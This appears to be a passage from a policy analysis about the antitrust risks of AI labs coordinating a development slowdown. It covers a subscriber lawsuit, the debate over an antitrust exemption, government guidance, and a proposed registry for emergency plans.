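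On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and seek triple damages and a court order. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They rely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

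*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to prove an agreement between the companies, because executives can agree in public that slower progress would be wise without agreeing to slow down. A registry could give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence, such as two dated filings in which each company promises to pause if the other does.

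A waiver would reduce this risk, but it has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

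Guidance could include a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. The government currently offers little general guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, notes that the previous administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Federal agencies have since opened an inquiry into new ones. But federal guidance would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

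Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Until then, a registry could start with plans for removing stolen models, warning victims and sharing emergency contacts. These plans do not require rivals to agree on how fast to develop or release their products, so they are probably safer legally. The authority could collect plans for pauses separately and keep them from competitors. That would reduce the legal risk, but a company deciding whether to pause would still not know what its rivals would do.
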